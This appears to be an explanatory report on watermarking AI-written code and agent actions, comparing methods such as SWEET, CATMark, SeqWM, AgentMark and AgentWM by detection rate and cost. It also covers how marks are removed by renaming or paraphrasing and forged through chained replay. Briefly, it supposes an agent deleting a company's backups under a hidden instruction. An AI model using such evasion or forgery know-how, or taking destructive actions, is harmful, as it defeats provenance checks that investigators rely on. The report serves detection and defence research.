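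Lee and colleagues compared the two methods at a false positive rate below 5%, using settings that reduced the pass rate by roughly a tenth or less. Human solutions to these problems average 57 tokens.

| Benchmark | Pass rate, unmarked | List method: pass rate | List method: detected | SWEET: pass rate | SWEET: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 83.5% |
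| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 17.8% | 33.8% | 59.0% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15.2% | 23.7% | 38.4% |

SWEET is clearly better, but it still misses two in five marked programs on MBPP and three in five on DS-1000. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues searched up to 60 combinations of green share, δ and threshold and reported the best ones for each benchmark. A company would have to choose its settings before it knew what users would ask for.

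Longer programs made the watermark easier to detect, though not always. On ClassEval, where the model writes a whole Python class and reference solutions average 352 tokens, SWEET's detector caught 92% of marked outputs. It caught 81.7% of marked C++ functions but only 45.7% of marked Java functions, although reference solutions in both languages average about 100 tokens.

The detector needs the model, and ideally the prompt, to recalculate the entropies. An investigator who finds a suspicious script usually has neither. Lee and colleagues tried replacing the true prompt with generic ones, such as the first line of an unnamed Python function. Detection got worse but remained better than with the list method. They also marked code from a 13-billion-parameter model and checked it with a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, which made little difference to detection.

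### Weighting tokens and predicting their entropy

A fixed threshold treats a token just below it as worthless and a token just above it as fully informative. Lu and colleagues proposed entropy-weighted detection in 2024 to avoid this. Their detector gives each token a weight w_t that rises with its entropy, and calculates

z = (Σ_green w_t − γ Σ w_t) / √(γ(1 − γ) Σ w_t²)

The first sum covers only the green tokens, and the others cover all tokens. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary z-score. In the 60-token example, weights equal to entropy would give almost the same result as SWEET, since the certain tokens would add nothing to the sums. The results differ more for programs with many moderately uncertain tokens, each of which can now contribute a little. But weighting changes only the detector. The software still nudges every token, so the mark damages the code as much as before.

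Gu and colleagues wanted a detector that doesn't need the original model, because running that model takes a lot of computation and giving it to outsiders could leak it. They found it hard to train a small network to predict the exact entropy of the next token, but easier to train it to predict whether the entropy is high or low. In their predictor, a small language model converts the preceding text into a list of numbers, and a simple network uses those numbers to make the prediction. The whole predictor has 130 million parameters, compared with 15.5 billion for StarCoder, the model whose code they marked.

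On HumanEval, the small predictor caught 78.7% of marked programs, and weighted detection with the full model caught 78.0%. On MBPP, the predictor caught 53.4% and weighted detection caught 67.8%. The HumanEval result better indicates how the predictor would perform on new code, because Gu and colleagues trained it on MBPP data. An outsider might therefore be able to check code without access to the model. However, marking lowered the pass rate from 33.4% to 29.4% on HumanEval and from 37.8% to 30.1% on MBPP.

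Gu and colleagues' method also searches for an entropy threshold for each text. It starts with a high threshold and lowers it in steps, tracking the number of green tokens and the share of tokens counted. This search could raise the false positive rate, because it uses the number of green tokens and can settle on a threshold at which they happen to be numerous. Gu and colleagues argue that false positives are unaffected because unmarked text has the same distribution of z-scores at any threshold, but that holds only for a threshold chosen in advance. Anyone using the method would therefore need to measure its false positive rate on unmarked code.

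### Code mixed with prose

Agents often mix code with comments and explanations, and one entropy threshold rarely suits both. A low threshold lets the mark interfere with the code, and a high one leaves much of the prose unmarked. *CATMARK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varies the threshold with the context. It compares the model's current next-token probabilities with those of earlier steps and groups similar steps. Code and comments tend to fall into different groups without anyone labelling them.

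Each group has its own threshold, which depends on the group's average entropy μ. The software leaves a share e^(−μ) of the group's tokens unmarked, starting with the most predictable. It marks about the top 10% of tokens by entropy when μ is 0.1, and about 63% when μ is 1. The detector has no access to the groups, so it calculates a single threshold for the whole text and weights the tokens above it by entropy.

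Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to solve each problem and comment on every line. In their timing test on HumanEval, the outputs averaged more than 550 tokens. The table gives pass rates and detection power at a false positive rate below 5%.

| Method | HumanEval: pass rate | HumanEval: detected | MBPP: pass rate | MBPP: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List method | 74.4% | 21.3% | 50.5% | 10.4% |
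| SWEET, threshold 0.6 | 81.1% | 67.7% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| SWEET, threshold 1.2 | 82.3% | 43.9% | 51.5% | 33.4% |
| Entropy-weighted detection | 74.6% | 81.7% | 50.5% | 64.4% |
| CATMark | 82.3% | 82.9% | 51.6% | 67.2% |

CATMark combines the pass rate of the cautious SWEET setting with the detection power of weighting. This is a real gain on HumanEval, but on MBPP CATMark is only slightly better than SWEET with a threshold of 0.6. The main comparison has no unmarked programs, but a side experiment provides a partial substitute. One variant set its threshold so high that the detector found nothing, so its output was effectively unmarked. That variant passed 81.4% of HumanEval and 51.8% of MBPP, compared with 82.9% and 50.7% for standard CATMark in the same experiment. The mark therefore seems to have reduced pass rates little, if at all.

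When Zhang and colleagues lowered the false positive rate from 5% to 1%, the share of watermarked programs they detected fell from 85.4% to 70.1% on HumanEval and from 68.6% to 48.4% on MBPP. At the 5% rate, they detected 99% of watermarked mathematical explanations and 100% of watermarked answers to programming questions, both of which contain more prose.

CATMark would be less suitable for short commands. It needs a few observations to set a group's threshold, so it marks the first five tokens of every group, however predictable they are. These tokens are a small share of a long program but may make up nearly all of a short command.

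### Designing the mark for predictable tokens

SWEET and its successors start from the list method and limit the damage it does. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the design as an optimisation problem. Each token gets a score that depends on the key, and the detector averages the scores over the text. The design aims to raise the average for marked text as far as possible above the average for unmarked text, even for the least favourable probabilities the model might produce. The mark must also be distribution-preserving.

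Suppose the model would write "sum" with a probability of 90% and "total" with a probability of 10%, and that every score is 0 or 1. Under a quarter of the keys, "total" scores 1 and "sum" scores 0. The software can write "total" only under those keys, 40% of the time, which keeps its overall probability at 10%. The average score rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A single round of SynthID-Text's tournament would raise it only to 0.545, though SynthID-Text normally uses many rounds.

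This works best if any two tokens have different scores under as many keys as possible. Designers of error-correcting codes face the same problem when they choose codewords that a receiver won't confuse, so Tsur and colleagues based their watermark, SimplexWater, on a known solution, the simplex code.

HeavyWater is not limited to scores of 0 and 1 and draws them from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few scores are far higher than the rest. The software can then choose an unlikely token only under keys that give it an exceptionally high score, so that a single such token supplies a lot of evidence. Tsur and colleagues prove that Aaronson's rule belongs to the same family but draws its scores from a distribution with a lighter tail.

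Both marks were tested on code completion with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In this task, the most likely token had a probability of at least 50% at 93% of steps. Detection was measured by the p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high. Compared with the list method at δ = 2, the new marks improved the exponent of the p-value by up to 250%, which would turn a p-value of 1 in 100 into 1 in 10 million.

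These results are weaker evidence than the pass rates of whether marked code works, because Tsur and colleagues measured distortion by the probability that the original model assigns to the marked text. In most of their experiments, the random numbers came from a counter instead of the preceding tokens. A detector then needs each token's original position, which it may not have if someone has deleted a line. SimplexWater performed about as well when the random numbers came from the preceding tokens. Both marks slowed generation by about 30%, compared with about 10% for the list method.

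Better scores help little when the model has little choice about what to write. If "sum" had a probability of 99.9%, the average score in the example would rise by only 0.001. The same experiments include factual questions whose answers leave little room for variation. HeavyWater's average evidence on long-form answers corresponded to a p-value of about 1 in 100 million. The p-value was about 0.02 on a test of factual recall and about 0.5 on one of conceptual knowledge, which is no evidence of a watermark.

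*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) also derives watermarks by maximising detectability subject to a limit on lost quality, and identifies reduced diversity as a further drawback. A watermark can leave each answer as good as before but make repeated answers more alike. This matters to programmers who ask a model for several solutions and keep the one that passes their tests.

### Marking whole programs by meaning

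Two programs can solve the same problem, one with a loop and the other with a built-in function. A model could easily produce either, but once it has chosen an approach, each token may be fairly predictable. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) argue in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* that marks on single tokens make poor use of this freedom. Marking a whole output lets the software compare finished alternatives instead of adjusting one token at a time, though it doesn't add entropy.

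Earlier methods of this kind, such as SemStamp, turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The key divides the space of possible embeddings into valid and invalid regions. The software generates sentences until one falls in a valid region or it runs out of attempts.

This works for stories because their possible next sentences differ widely in meaning. But all good translations of a sentence mean nearly the same thing, so their points lie close together and often share a region. If that region is invalid, the software must either accept a bad translation or leave a good one unmarked. Le and colleagues call this failure "region collapse".

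Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. The embeddings of good translations of the same sentence had an average similarity of 0.97. SemStamp divides the embedding space with random planes. With three planes, two points at this similarity have a 78% chance of falling in the same region.

Le and colleagues' method, SeqMark, spreads the points out:

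1. The software generates a set of likely outputs for the prompt, 50 in the main experiments, and averages their embeddings.
2. It subtracts this average from the embedding of each candidate, which removes what the candidates have in common and leaves their differences.
3. It divides the space of differences into valid and invalid regions, and generates candidates until one falls in a valid region.

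After the subtraction, the average similarity of the translations was 0.01, and the chance that two of them shared a region when using three planes fell to 13%.

On MBPP, CodeLlama-7B's pass rate was 33.6% with SeqMark and 33.8% without a mark. SeqMark's detector caught 86% of marked programs, and SWEET's caught 62.3%. But both had much higher false positive rates than in the other experiments. Le and colleagues report that 76% of the programs SeqMark flagged carried a mark. If the test contained equal numbers of marked and human-written programs, SeqMark wrongly flagged about 27% of the human-written ones, and SWEET about 16%.

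The false positive rate is high because a short program counts as a single unit. The detector checks only whether the program falls in a valid region, so if a quarter of the regions are valid, about a quarter of unmarked programs will pass by chance. The basic limit allows near-certain detection at that error rate even when the model has only four equally likely outputs. To reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, only one region in a thousand could be valid. The software would then have to generate about a thousand candidates on average, and the model would need to be able to write enough different correct programs to supply them.

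Le and colleagues also pooled outputs in groups of 30 and separated marked from unmarked groups perfectly. An investigator could do the same with 30 programs known to share a source, but not with a single disputed program. The detector also needs the prompt, the model and the exact outputs used to compute the average. Using a small network to predict the average from the prompt reduces what the detector needs, but on translations it lowered the F1 score, which combines missed marks and false alarms, from 80.2 to 71.4.

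### Renaming, reformatting and rewriting

Variable names don't affect how a program runs, so a model can choose them freely, and they carry much of the watermark. Programmers often rename them, which removes that part of the mark. In the list method, renaming a variable also disturbs the token after it, because the detector works out that token's green list from the new name instead of the original.

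Lee and colleagues replaced the variable names in 273 marked MBPP programs with random strings of two to five characters. When they renamed every variable, SWEET's AUROC fell to about 0.8. In their other experiments, an AUROC of about 0.82 corresponded to detecting about 40% of marked programs at a 5% false positive rate. Gu and colleagues also found that SWEET's AUROC fell below 0.8, while their own method and entropy-weighted detection stayed at around 0.9. Weighted detection may hold up better because it uses evidence from more of the program.

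Rewriting the whole text does more damage to the watermark. Gu and colleagues ran marked programs through Dipper, a paraphrasing model, and AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.67 for all four methods they compared. Dipper's developers trained it mainly on ordinary language, so it may have broken some of the programs. A coding model could probably rewrite a program and keep it working. Le and colleagues acknowledge that SeqMark is particularly vulnerable to rewriting. By design, it places similar outputs in different regions, so a small change in meaning may be enough to move a program out of a valid region.

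The experiments mostly test renaming and rewriting, but in theory automatic formatting also weakens a watermark. Many companies run a formatter on all their code to standardise spacing, line breaks and quotation marks. The model's choices between layouts then contribute nothing to detection, as with the reordered arguments of the payment call. Tools that compress web code usually shorten local names and remove comments as well, so a watermark can survive only in the program's structure, where the model had the least choice.

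### Short commands and structured formats

The benchmark programs are short for software, but they are longer and less constrained than most commands. Lee and colleagues found that SWEET's overall AUROC was 0.94 on HumanEval and 0.87 on MBPP, but reached 1.0 on both once the text was longer than 70 tokens. The errors must therefore lie mostly among the shorter programs, and a command to delete a folder may have fewer than ten tokens.

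An unmarked token is green about half the time, so keeping the false positive rate to 5% requires at least five marked tokens, even if all of them are green. A rate of about 3 in 100,000, which corresponds to z = 4, requires fifteen. The note in the invoice payment, "Payment for invoice 88", has only about five tokens, and the invoice determines the "88", so a watermark cannot influence it.

None of these experiments used JSON, SQL queries, configuration files or tables, and published tests on such formats appear to be rare. Zhang and colleagues mention agents that produce structured data as a reason for their work, but their benchmarks contain only code, mathematics and question answering. Claims about watermarks in tool calls therefore rest on theory and on the results for code.

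For tool calls, unlike code, a developer can supply a schema, a formal description of the fields and types of value an output must contain. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that would violate the schema to zero. Where the schema allows only one token, such as a closing bracket or the rest of a field name, the entropy is exactly zero.

The watermark would have to act after this filter, since it could otherwise favour tokens that the filter then removes. A detector with the schema could skip all the forced tokens without running the model, which would make SWEET's approach more exact and require less computation. Few tokens would then remain to test, because the user's request usually fixes most of the other values, as the invoice did in the payment call.

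Formats differ in how much room they leave for a watermark. An SQL query allows some harmless choices, such as table aliases and the order of conditions, and a configuration file may contain comments. The cells in a table of measurements allow no such choices, because changing a number makes the data wrong. The most promising case is a long file with a free-text field in every record, such as a product description, because a detector could combine evidence from many small choices. Most of that evidence would come from the descriptions, so a program that copied only the identifiers and prices would lose the watermark.

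## Experiments on marking an agent's choice of actions

An agent has little choice about most of the tokens in a tool call, but it can often choose which tool to call. In *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured this freedom in agents that solve mathematics problems. The entropy of the next token jumped at the start of each action and fell as the model wrote the action out.

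Several groups have watermarked an agent's choice of actions instead of its words. A behavioural watermark uses a secret key to influence which tool the agent calls, the order of its calls, or which of several equivalent routes it takes. The detector looks for the resulting pattern in the list of actions, regardless of how they are worded.

A watermark still can't be detected reliably from a single decision. If an agent is equally likely to choose any of ten tools, the basic limit holds detection power to at most 1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A detector has to combine evidence over a trajectory, which is the sequence of actions an agent takes in one task, or over many trajectories.

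The earliest scheme, *Agent Guide*, dates from 2025 (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In its experiment, a language model played a social media user with six possible behaviours, such as liking, sharing and commenting. In each of 50 rounds, the model gave a probability for every behaviour. The software then used the key and the round number to select three behaviours, and raised their probabilities by at least half.

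An unmarked agent should choose one of the selected behaviours in about 25 of the 50 rounds. The marked agents did so in about 40, giving z-scores of 4 to 4.8, while unmarked agents scored at most 1.4. Raising the selected behaviours' probabilities by half would increase the expected count only from 25 to 30, so the software must usually have steered the agents much more strongly. The experiment did not measure whether the steering worsened their performance on any task.

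### A mark based on the last three actions

Agent Guide's detector needs the number of every round. If one action is missing from the log, all later actions have the wrong number, and the detector compares them with the wrong behaviours. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, replaced the round number with the agent's recent history. Their method, SeqWM, selects each action as follows:

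1. The model gives a probability P(b) for every available action b.
2. The software combines the secret key with the last three actions. From this it derives eight lists, each with three of the available actions.
3. For each action, the software counts how many of the eight lists contain it. This count is s(b).
4. The software draws the next action from the adjusted probabilities

P′(b) = P(b) · exp(γ · s(b)/8) / Z

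Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and γ sets the strength of the mark. This adjustment is called an exponential tilt. With γ = 2, an action on all eight lists becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to an action on none. Most pairs of actions differ by fewer lists. If two actions are equally likely and one is on five lists and the other on three, the probability of the first rises from 50% to 62%.

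The detector moves along the log one action at a time. At each position, it rebuilds the eight lists from three consecutive actions, counts how many of the lists contain the fourth action, and adds that count to a running total. The same three actions always produce the same lists, so it doesn't matter where in the task the four actions occurred.

An ordinary z-test would give too many false positives, because agents repeat sequences of actions, much as human texts repeat pairs of words. An and colleagues therefore also score the same log with 1,000 random keys. If K of them score at least as high as the real key, the p-value is (1 + K)/1,001. The same repetitions affect the scores of the random keys and the real one, so the false positive rate stays at or below the chosen threshold regardless of how the agent behaves. With 1,000 keys, the p-value cannot fall below about 0.001, so an investigator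 who needed a false positive rate of one in a million would have to try about a million keys.

An and colleagues tested SeqWM with three small open models on three benchmarks. In ToolBench, agents answer requests by calling online services. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away. OASIS simulates a social network. The table gives SeqWM's z-scores, calculated from the random keys:

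| Model | ToolBench | ALFWorld | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7.77 | 9.45 | 4.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.22 | 10.18 | 5.16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.48 | 11.44 | 2.53 |

Unmarked agents scored between −0.93 and 0.21. Eight of the nine marked results have the lowest p-value that 1,000 keys allow. The ninth, Qwen on OASIS, has a p-value of 0.010, at the threshold. Agent Guide never scored above 1.83 in the same tests, far below the scores in its developers' own experiment.

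These scores come from long records. A ToolBench task had at most six actions, and the detector could score only the last three. An and colleagues' reported totals imply at least 380 scored actions on ToolBench and 690 on ALFWorld, so the detector must have combined many tasks. On OASIS it had about 100 actions.

Their approximate formula for the average z-score shows how much is necessary. If each list contains a share p₀ of the available actions and the log has T actions,

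z ≈ γ · √(p₀(1 − p₀)(T − 3)/8)

With γ = 2 and a third of the actions on each list, marked logs need about 50 actions to reach an average z-score of 2.3, which is roughly the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. About half of marked logs of that length would still fall below the threshold. With about 150 actions, the average rises to 4, and only about one marked log in twenty would fall below the threshold. The average z-score for a single six-action task would be about 0.6.

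The formula may not be reliable in detail. It predicts a stronger signal for one list than for eight at the same γ, but in the OASIS experiment the signal from a version with one list stayed close to that of unmarked behaviour even at γ = 3.

### When actions are missing from the log

Suppose that five of 100 actions go missing at random. On average, only the first 16 keep their original round numbers, which leaves little usable data for Agent Guide's detector. With SeqWM, each missing action spoils at most four of the 97 groups of four consecutive actions, so at least 77 groups stay intact.

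An and colleagues randomly deleted up to half of the actions in their logs. Agent Guide's detection rate collapsed after small deletions, while SeqWM's stayed close to perfect at first and then declined gradually. This decline is expected because the chance that four consecutive actions all survive is 66% when 10% of the log is missing, but only 24% when 30% is missing. The comparison is a little unfair to Agent Guide, whose mark had not passed the main test even with complete logs. An and colleagues did not test substitutions or adaptive attacks, which they leave to future work.

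### What steering does to the agent's work

An and colleagues state that SeqWM preserves the agent's usefulness, but their experiments measure detection and robustness, not task success. One of their settings gives reason to doubt the claim. Before applying the tilt, the software raises the probability of every available action to at least 0.2, and it later rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If an agent is certain which of five tools is right, the other four each get a weight of 0.2, so the probability of choosing the right tool drops from 100% to 56% before the key has any effect. If one of the other four tools deletes a database, the probability of choosing that tool rises from zero to 11%.

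This setting helps explain how SeqWM can mark an agent's decisions, because it creates some of the uncertainty a mark needs. A company could lower the minimum, but the detector would then need more actions wherever the agent is sure what to do.

*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much steering reduces an agent's performance. It applied the list method to actions, with half of the available actions on the green list and δ = 2. On a standard set of ALFWorld tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 89.5% to 78.8%, and successful tasks took 26.1 steps on average instead of 19.7. The loss was about two percentage points on another set of ALFWorld tasks and one point on ToolBench. Steering probably reduces performance more on long tasks, because one poor choice can lead to several further steps.

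Their own method, AgentMark, keeps the probabilities that the model states. Suppose the model gives "search" a probability of 50%, "open file" 30% and "ask user" 20%. The software then proceeds in three steps:

1. It splits the probabilities into groups of equally likely actions. "Search" alone gets a weight of 20%, "search" and "open file" together get 20%, and all three actions together get 60%.
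2. It picks a group at random according to these weights, using random numbers derived from the key and the context.
3. It picks an action within the group according to the next bits of a hidden message, such as the agent's identifier. The key scrambles the message so that its bits look random.

The agent picks "Search" from the first group 20% of the time, from the second 10% and from the third 20%, which adds up to its original 50%. A group with one action carries no message, a group of two carries one bit and a group of three carries about one and a half. The average is about 1.1 bits per choice. If one action had a probability of 97% and three others had 1% each, the average would be only 0.08 bits.

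An agent using AgentMark had success rates of 89.3% on the standard ALFWorld tasks and 59.7% on ToolBench, each 0.2 percentage points below the unmarked agent. The method therefore avoids the damage that biased choices cause, at least on these tasks. The agent's decisions carried 1.19 bits per action on ALFWorld but only 0.49 on ToolBench.

Reading an unknown 128-bit identifier with a false positive rate below 1% takes about 136 bits, which would require about 28 ToolBench tasks or six ALFWorld tasks. An investigator who already suspects a particular agent needs fewer bits, because each one that matches the agent's known identifier halves the chance of a coincidence. Ten bits would take about 20 actions on ToolBench, which is fewer than SeqWM needs but still far more than a single action.

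AgentMark spreads the identifier over all actions, so it can survive gaps in the log. But for each action that remains, the detector needs the context in which the agent chose it and the probabilities the model gave at the time. When Huang, Tan and colleagues reworded the agent's observations without changing their meaning and obtained the model's probabilities again, only 17% of the marked steps yielded the same bits as before. The operator would therefore have to keep a complete and accurate record of the agent's decisions, and an investigator with such a record, if it were trustworthy, would already know what the agent did.

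A behavioural watermark can work alongside a text watermark. When AgentMark and SynthID-Text were used together, AgentMark's identifier was still fully readable, and the SynthID detector detected 96.6% of the marked ToolBench outputs.

### Catching copied agents

Most of this research is about ownership. A competitor can give a company's agent thousands of tasks, record its actions and train a cheaper copy on them. To prove the theft, the owner can give the suspected copy as many test tasks as necessary, but someone investigating a dangerous action has only the record of that action.

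*On Protecting Agentic Systems' Intellectual Property via Watermarking* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentWM, a watermark designed to identify copies of an agent. An agent can often reach the same result in several ways. It can send an email through Outlook or Gmail, or move a file in one step instead of copying it and deleting the original. Wang and colleagues identified 101 sets of equivalent routes. AgentWM secretly selects 5 to 20 of these sets for each customer and favours one route in each set. A copy trained on that customer's records of the agent's actions picks up the same preferences.

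To test whether a model is a copy, the owner measures how often it takes each route. Wang and colleagues set aside 6,000 tasks across three fields for this test. With suitable thresholds, they almost perfectly separated 36 copies from 36 models that were not copies. Depending on the field, they identified the right customer 81% to 94% of the time from among about 50,000. The mark reduced quality only slightly. An AI judge's average score for the action sequences fell from 0.727 to 0.712 with δ = 2 and to 0.671 with δ = 5.

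AgentWM would hinder an investigation because it changes the list of actions after the agent produces it and before the customer sees it. Most commercial platforms hide the agent's reasoning, so this list may be the customer's only record. It could show Gmail when the agent had used Outlook. Both routes deliver the same email, but through different companies, and they leave traces in different places.

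Meng and colleagues' method, ActHook, protects training data instead of a running agent. The data's owner chooses some of the recorded trajectories and adds a secret phrase to the user's request and a harmless extra action, such as listing a folder's contents after creating a file. An agent trained on the data learns to take the extra action when a request contains the phrase.

The owner then runs a suspected agent with and without the phrase and compares how often the extra action appears. If the rates are q_k with the phrase and q_c without it, the number of runs needed is

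n ≥ (z_{1−α}·√(q_c(1 − q_c)) + z_{1−β}·√(q_k(1 − q_k)))² / (q_k − q_c)²

where α is the false positive rate, β is the chance of missing a real copy, and the z terms are the matching thresholds of the normal distribution. For α = 1% and β = 5%, about 26 runs are enough if the phrase raises the rate from 5% to 30%. If it raises the rate only to 10%, the owner needs about 400.

In tests on mathematics, web search and software tasks, ActHook had an average AUROC of 0.943 with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the agents' success rates barely changed. The test doesn't require help from whoever trained the agent. But the extra action appears mainly when someone supplies the phrase that triggers it, so an agent's ordinary actions carry no usable mark. A positive result shows what data the agent was trained on, but not who ran it on the day of an incident.

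### Renamed tools

SeqWM derives its lists from the exact names of the actions. If someone changes "send_payment" to "transfer_funds" throughout a log, the detector builds different lists and can no longer find the mark. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by marking the meanings of actions instead of their names.

The researchers used embeddings of tool names and descriptions to group 2,128 tools into 100 clusters of similar tools. The key and the cluster of the previous action determine which clusters are green. For 95% of actions, the software picks only among tools in green clusters, if the model gave at least one of them a nonzero probability. A renamed tool usually stays in its cluster, so the detector can still check it.

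Ji and colleagues compared this method with a version of SeqWM that uses exact names. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and ran the detector on 20 ToolBench tasks or three ALFWorld tasks at a time. The table shows the range of detection rates across the models at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Change to the log | ToolBench: names | ToolBench: clusters | ALFWorld: names | ALFWorld: clusters |
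|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 71–84% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Tools renamed | 5–17% | 49–66% | 0–1% | 92–97% |
| 30% of actions deleted | 81–93% | 45–59% | 90–94% | 65–79% |
| Both | 3–8% | 21–34% | 0–1% | 48–56% |

Clusters help a lot when tools are renamed, but they make detection worse when actions are missing and, on ToolBench, also when the log is intact. A simpler method, which may work better, is to use the same embeddings to match each renamed tool to the most similar known tool, then run a detector based on exact names. Ji and colleagues tested this in a separate comparison. On ToolBench, it caught 99% of marked logs with renamed tools, and 90% when actions were also missing.

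The clusters also reduce how much information a watermark can carry. On ToolBench, the agents' decisions had an average entropy of 1.3 to 2.0 bits, so an ideal watermark might collect ten bits in five to eight actions. Grouping the tools into clusters loses at least half of the usable capacity. Ji and colleagues calculate that a 128-bit identifier would need at least 422 actions.

These entropy figures depend on how the software prompts the model for its probabilities. Two ways of prompting gave entropies that were only weakly correlated across steps (0.13). This matters for AgentMark too, because it preserves the probabilities the model gives when prompted, which may differ from those that would govern its choices without such a prompt.

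Steering with clusters changes many decisions. The marked agents chose the unmarked agent's preferred action 72% to 83% of the time on ToolBench and 56% to 70% of the time on ALFWorld. Some of the other choices may have been just as good, but the ToolBench experiment could not show whether the agents would have completed their tasks, because they received no real results from the tools they called.

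### Forging another agent's mark

Someone who can forge a behavioural watermark can make another company's agent look responsible for an attack. According to Ji and colleagues, earlier work on agent watermarks studied only removal, not forgery.

If the embeddings and clusters are public, an attacker can forge the watermark by studying a marked trajectory, working out which clusters are green and choosing new actions from them. This attack succeeded every time in Ji and colleagues' test.

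The defence replaces the public clusters with secret regions. The key defines random planes that divide the embedding space, and a keyed hash function determines which regions are green. With eight planes, the regions are so large that nearly all new actions fall into one the attacker has already observed, and 21% of forgeries succeeded. With 64 planes, the attacker has rarely seen a new action's region before and has to guess whether it is green. The success rate of forgeries fell to 1.2% in the main ToolBench test, no higher than the false positive rate. It was somewhat higher with other embeddings and on ALFWorld.

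However, small regions may undo the protection against renaming. Ji and colleagues report that renaming a tool moves its embedding by 0.43 on average. If the embeddings have length one, this is an angle of about 25 degrees, and a random plane separates the old name from the new one about 14% of the time. Both names would then fall on the same side of all 64 planes less than once in 10,000 cases. Ji and colleagues tested forgery and renaming with different settings, so their results do not establish that one watermark can resist both attacks at full strength.

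The defence also assumes that the attacker needs new actions. An attacker can instead copy pieces of the real agent's behaviour, which already carry the mark. Ji and colleagues tried several versions:

- **Shuffled steps:** Copying single actions and changing their order never worked, because the mark depends on which action follows which.
- **Copied stretches:** When the forged log consisted entirely of stretches of five copied actions, it passed 83% of the time. The rate fell to 44% when a quarter of the log was the attacker's own behaviour, and to 12% when half was. An attacker with three attempts at 44% would succeed at least once 82% of the time.
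- **Chained replay:** The attacker notes which actions followed which in the real logs and builds new sequences from these pairs. The forgeries passed 76% to 98% of the time, about as often as the owner's real logs.

A longer history does not solve the problem. When the detector considered the two previous actions instead of one, an attacker who copied sequences of three actions succeeded 98% of the time. With a history of five actions, the rate fell to 73%, but only because the attacker ran out of examples to copy.

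Ji and colleagues present chained replay as an unsolved problem and describe watermarks as "provenance signals, not authentication infrastructure". They did not test whether the forged sequences would run as real actions. Some might not, which would make them harder to use. The sample was small, with about 30 pooled logs per model on each benchmark.

### Finding out which agent wrote what

Several agents often work on one task, and the system may output only a final report. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, try to recover each agent's contribution from the text alone. Their method, implicit execution tracing, marks words instead of actions, but it is closer in purpose to an investigation than most behavioural watermarks are.

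Each agent has its own key, which slightly shifts its token probabilities. An auditor holds a register of all the keys. The auditor's software moves a window of 64 tokens along the text, 16 tokens at a time, and calculates how well each key fits the tokens in the window. Where the best-fitting key changes, the software marks a boundary between two agents.

In texts by four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The list method with a separate key for each agent achieved 79% to 83%, so most of the benefit comes from giving the agents different keys. A language model guessing from the unmarked text got at most 32% right. The method did not significantly change success on two sets of mathematics problems.

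Nian and colleagues also tested whether the recovered names help to explain failures. They gave a language model records of failed tasks and asked which agent had made the decisive mistake. The model was right in 35% to 54% of cases with the original names, depending on how they asked, in 21% to 24% with the recovered names, and in at most 4% without names. Knowing who wrote each passage therefore helps, but the model often blamed the wrong agent even with the original names.

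Every agent has to apply its mark honestly, and Nian and colleagues do not consider deliberate removal or forgery. The method also needs enough text. A tool call usually has few tokens that the model can choose freely, so even one that fills a whole window may not contain enough evidence. The order of passages in a report may not match the order in which the agents acted, or show which agent instructed another.

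### Attributing one harmful action

Suppose an agent's log contains 100 actions, and the sixtieth deleted a company's backups. SeqWM's detector might establish that the log as a whole carries the agent's mark, but not that the agent deleted the backups. If an intruder had inserted that action, it would affect only four of the groups the detector counts, and the log would probably still pass. No single action has much influence on the total, which is also why the detector tolerates missing actions.

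A mark on the deletion alone would be too weak to help, even if the agent had ten equally likely options. If the agent was almost certain to delete the backups, perhaps because of a hidden instruction, a distribution-preserving mark would have barely influenced the decision.

Every method that marks an agent's choices as it works also requires the cooperation of the operator, who must build the mark into the software that selects the actions and keep the key secret. Attackers who run their own agents have no reason to do this, and an intruder who controls the harness could switch the mark off. A cooperative operator could instead have the harness sign a record of each action, which would give stronger evidence of origin and would work even when only one action was possible.

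## Watermarking in use and the outputs European rules leave unmarked

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have watermarked text their models write, but not their agents' choice of actions. Google did so before any European law required it, while Anthropic did so to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act does not require providers to mark source code, web requests or one-word answers.

### Claude's watermark

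When Anthropic explained its text watermark on 14 August 2026, it said it would include the watermark in future Claude models and add it to older ones over the following months. Anthropic now lists 19 models that support it, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark covers the Claude apps, the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software, and agent products such as Claude Code, which writes and runs programs. It also covers Claude models offered through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to one region.

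The watermark is applied at the model level, whatever product the text comes from, so an agent's tool calls probably go through the same keyed draw as its prose. Anthropic does not discuss tool calls. In the payment call for invoice 88, the draw could affect little except the wording of the note.

Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark where the output has to be exact. Its version of SynthID-Text needs no separate setting for this, because a token with a probability near 1 wins the tournament under almost any key.

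Code generally carries less of the mark for the same reason. Anthropic names comments as one place where the model still has arbitrary choices, and says the effect on the code itself is negligible. This suggests that much of the watermark in a program is in its comments, which anyone can delete without changing what the program does.

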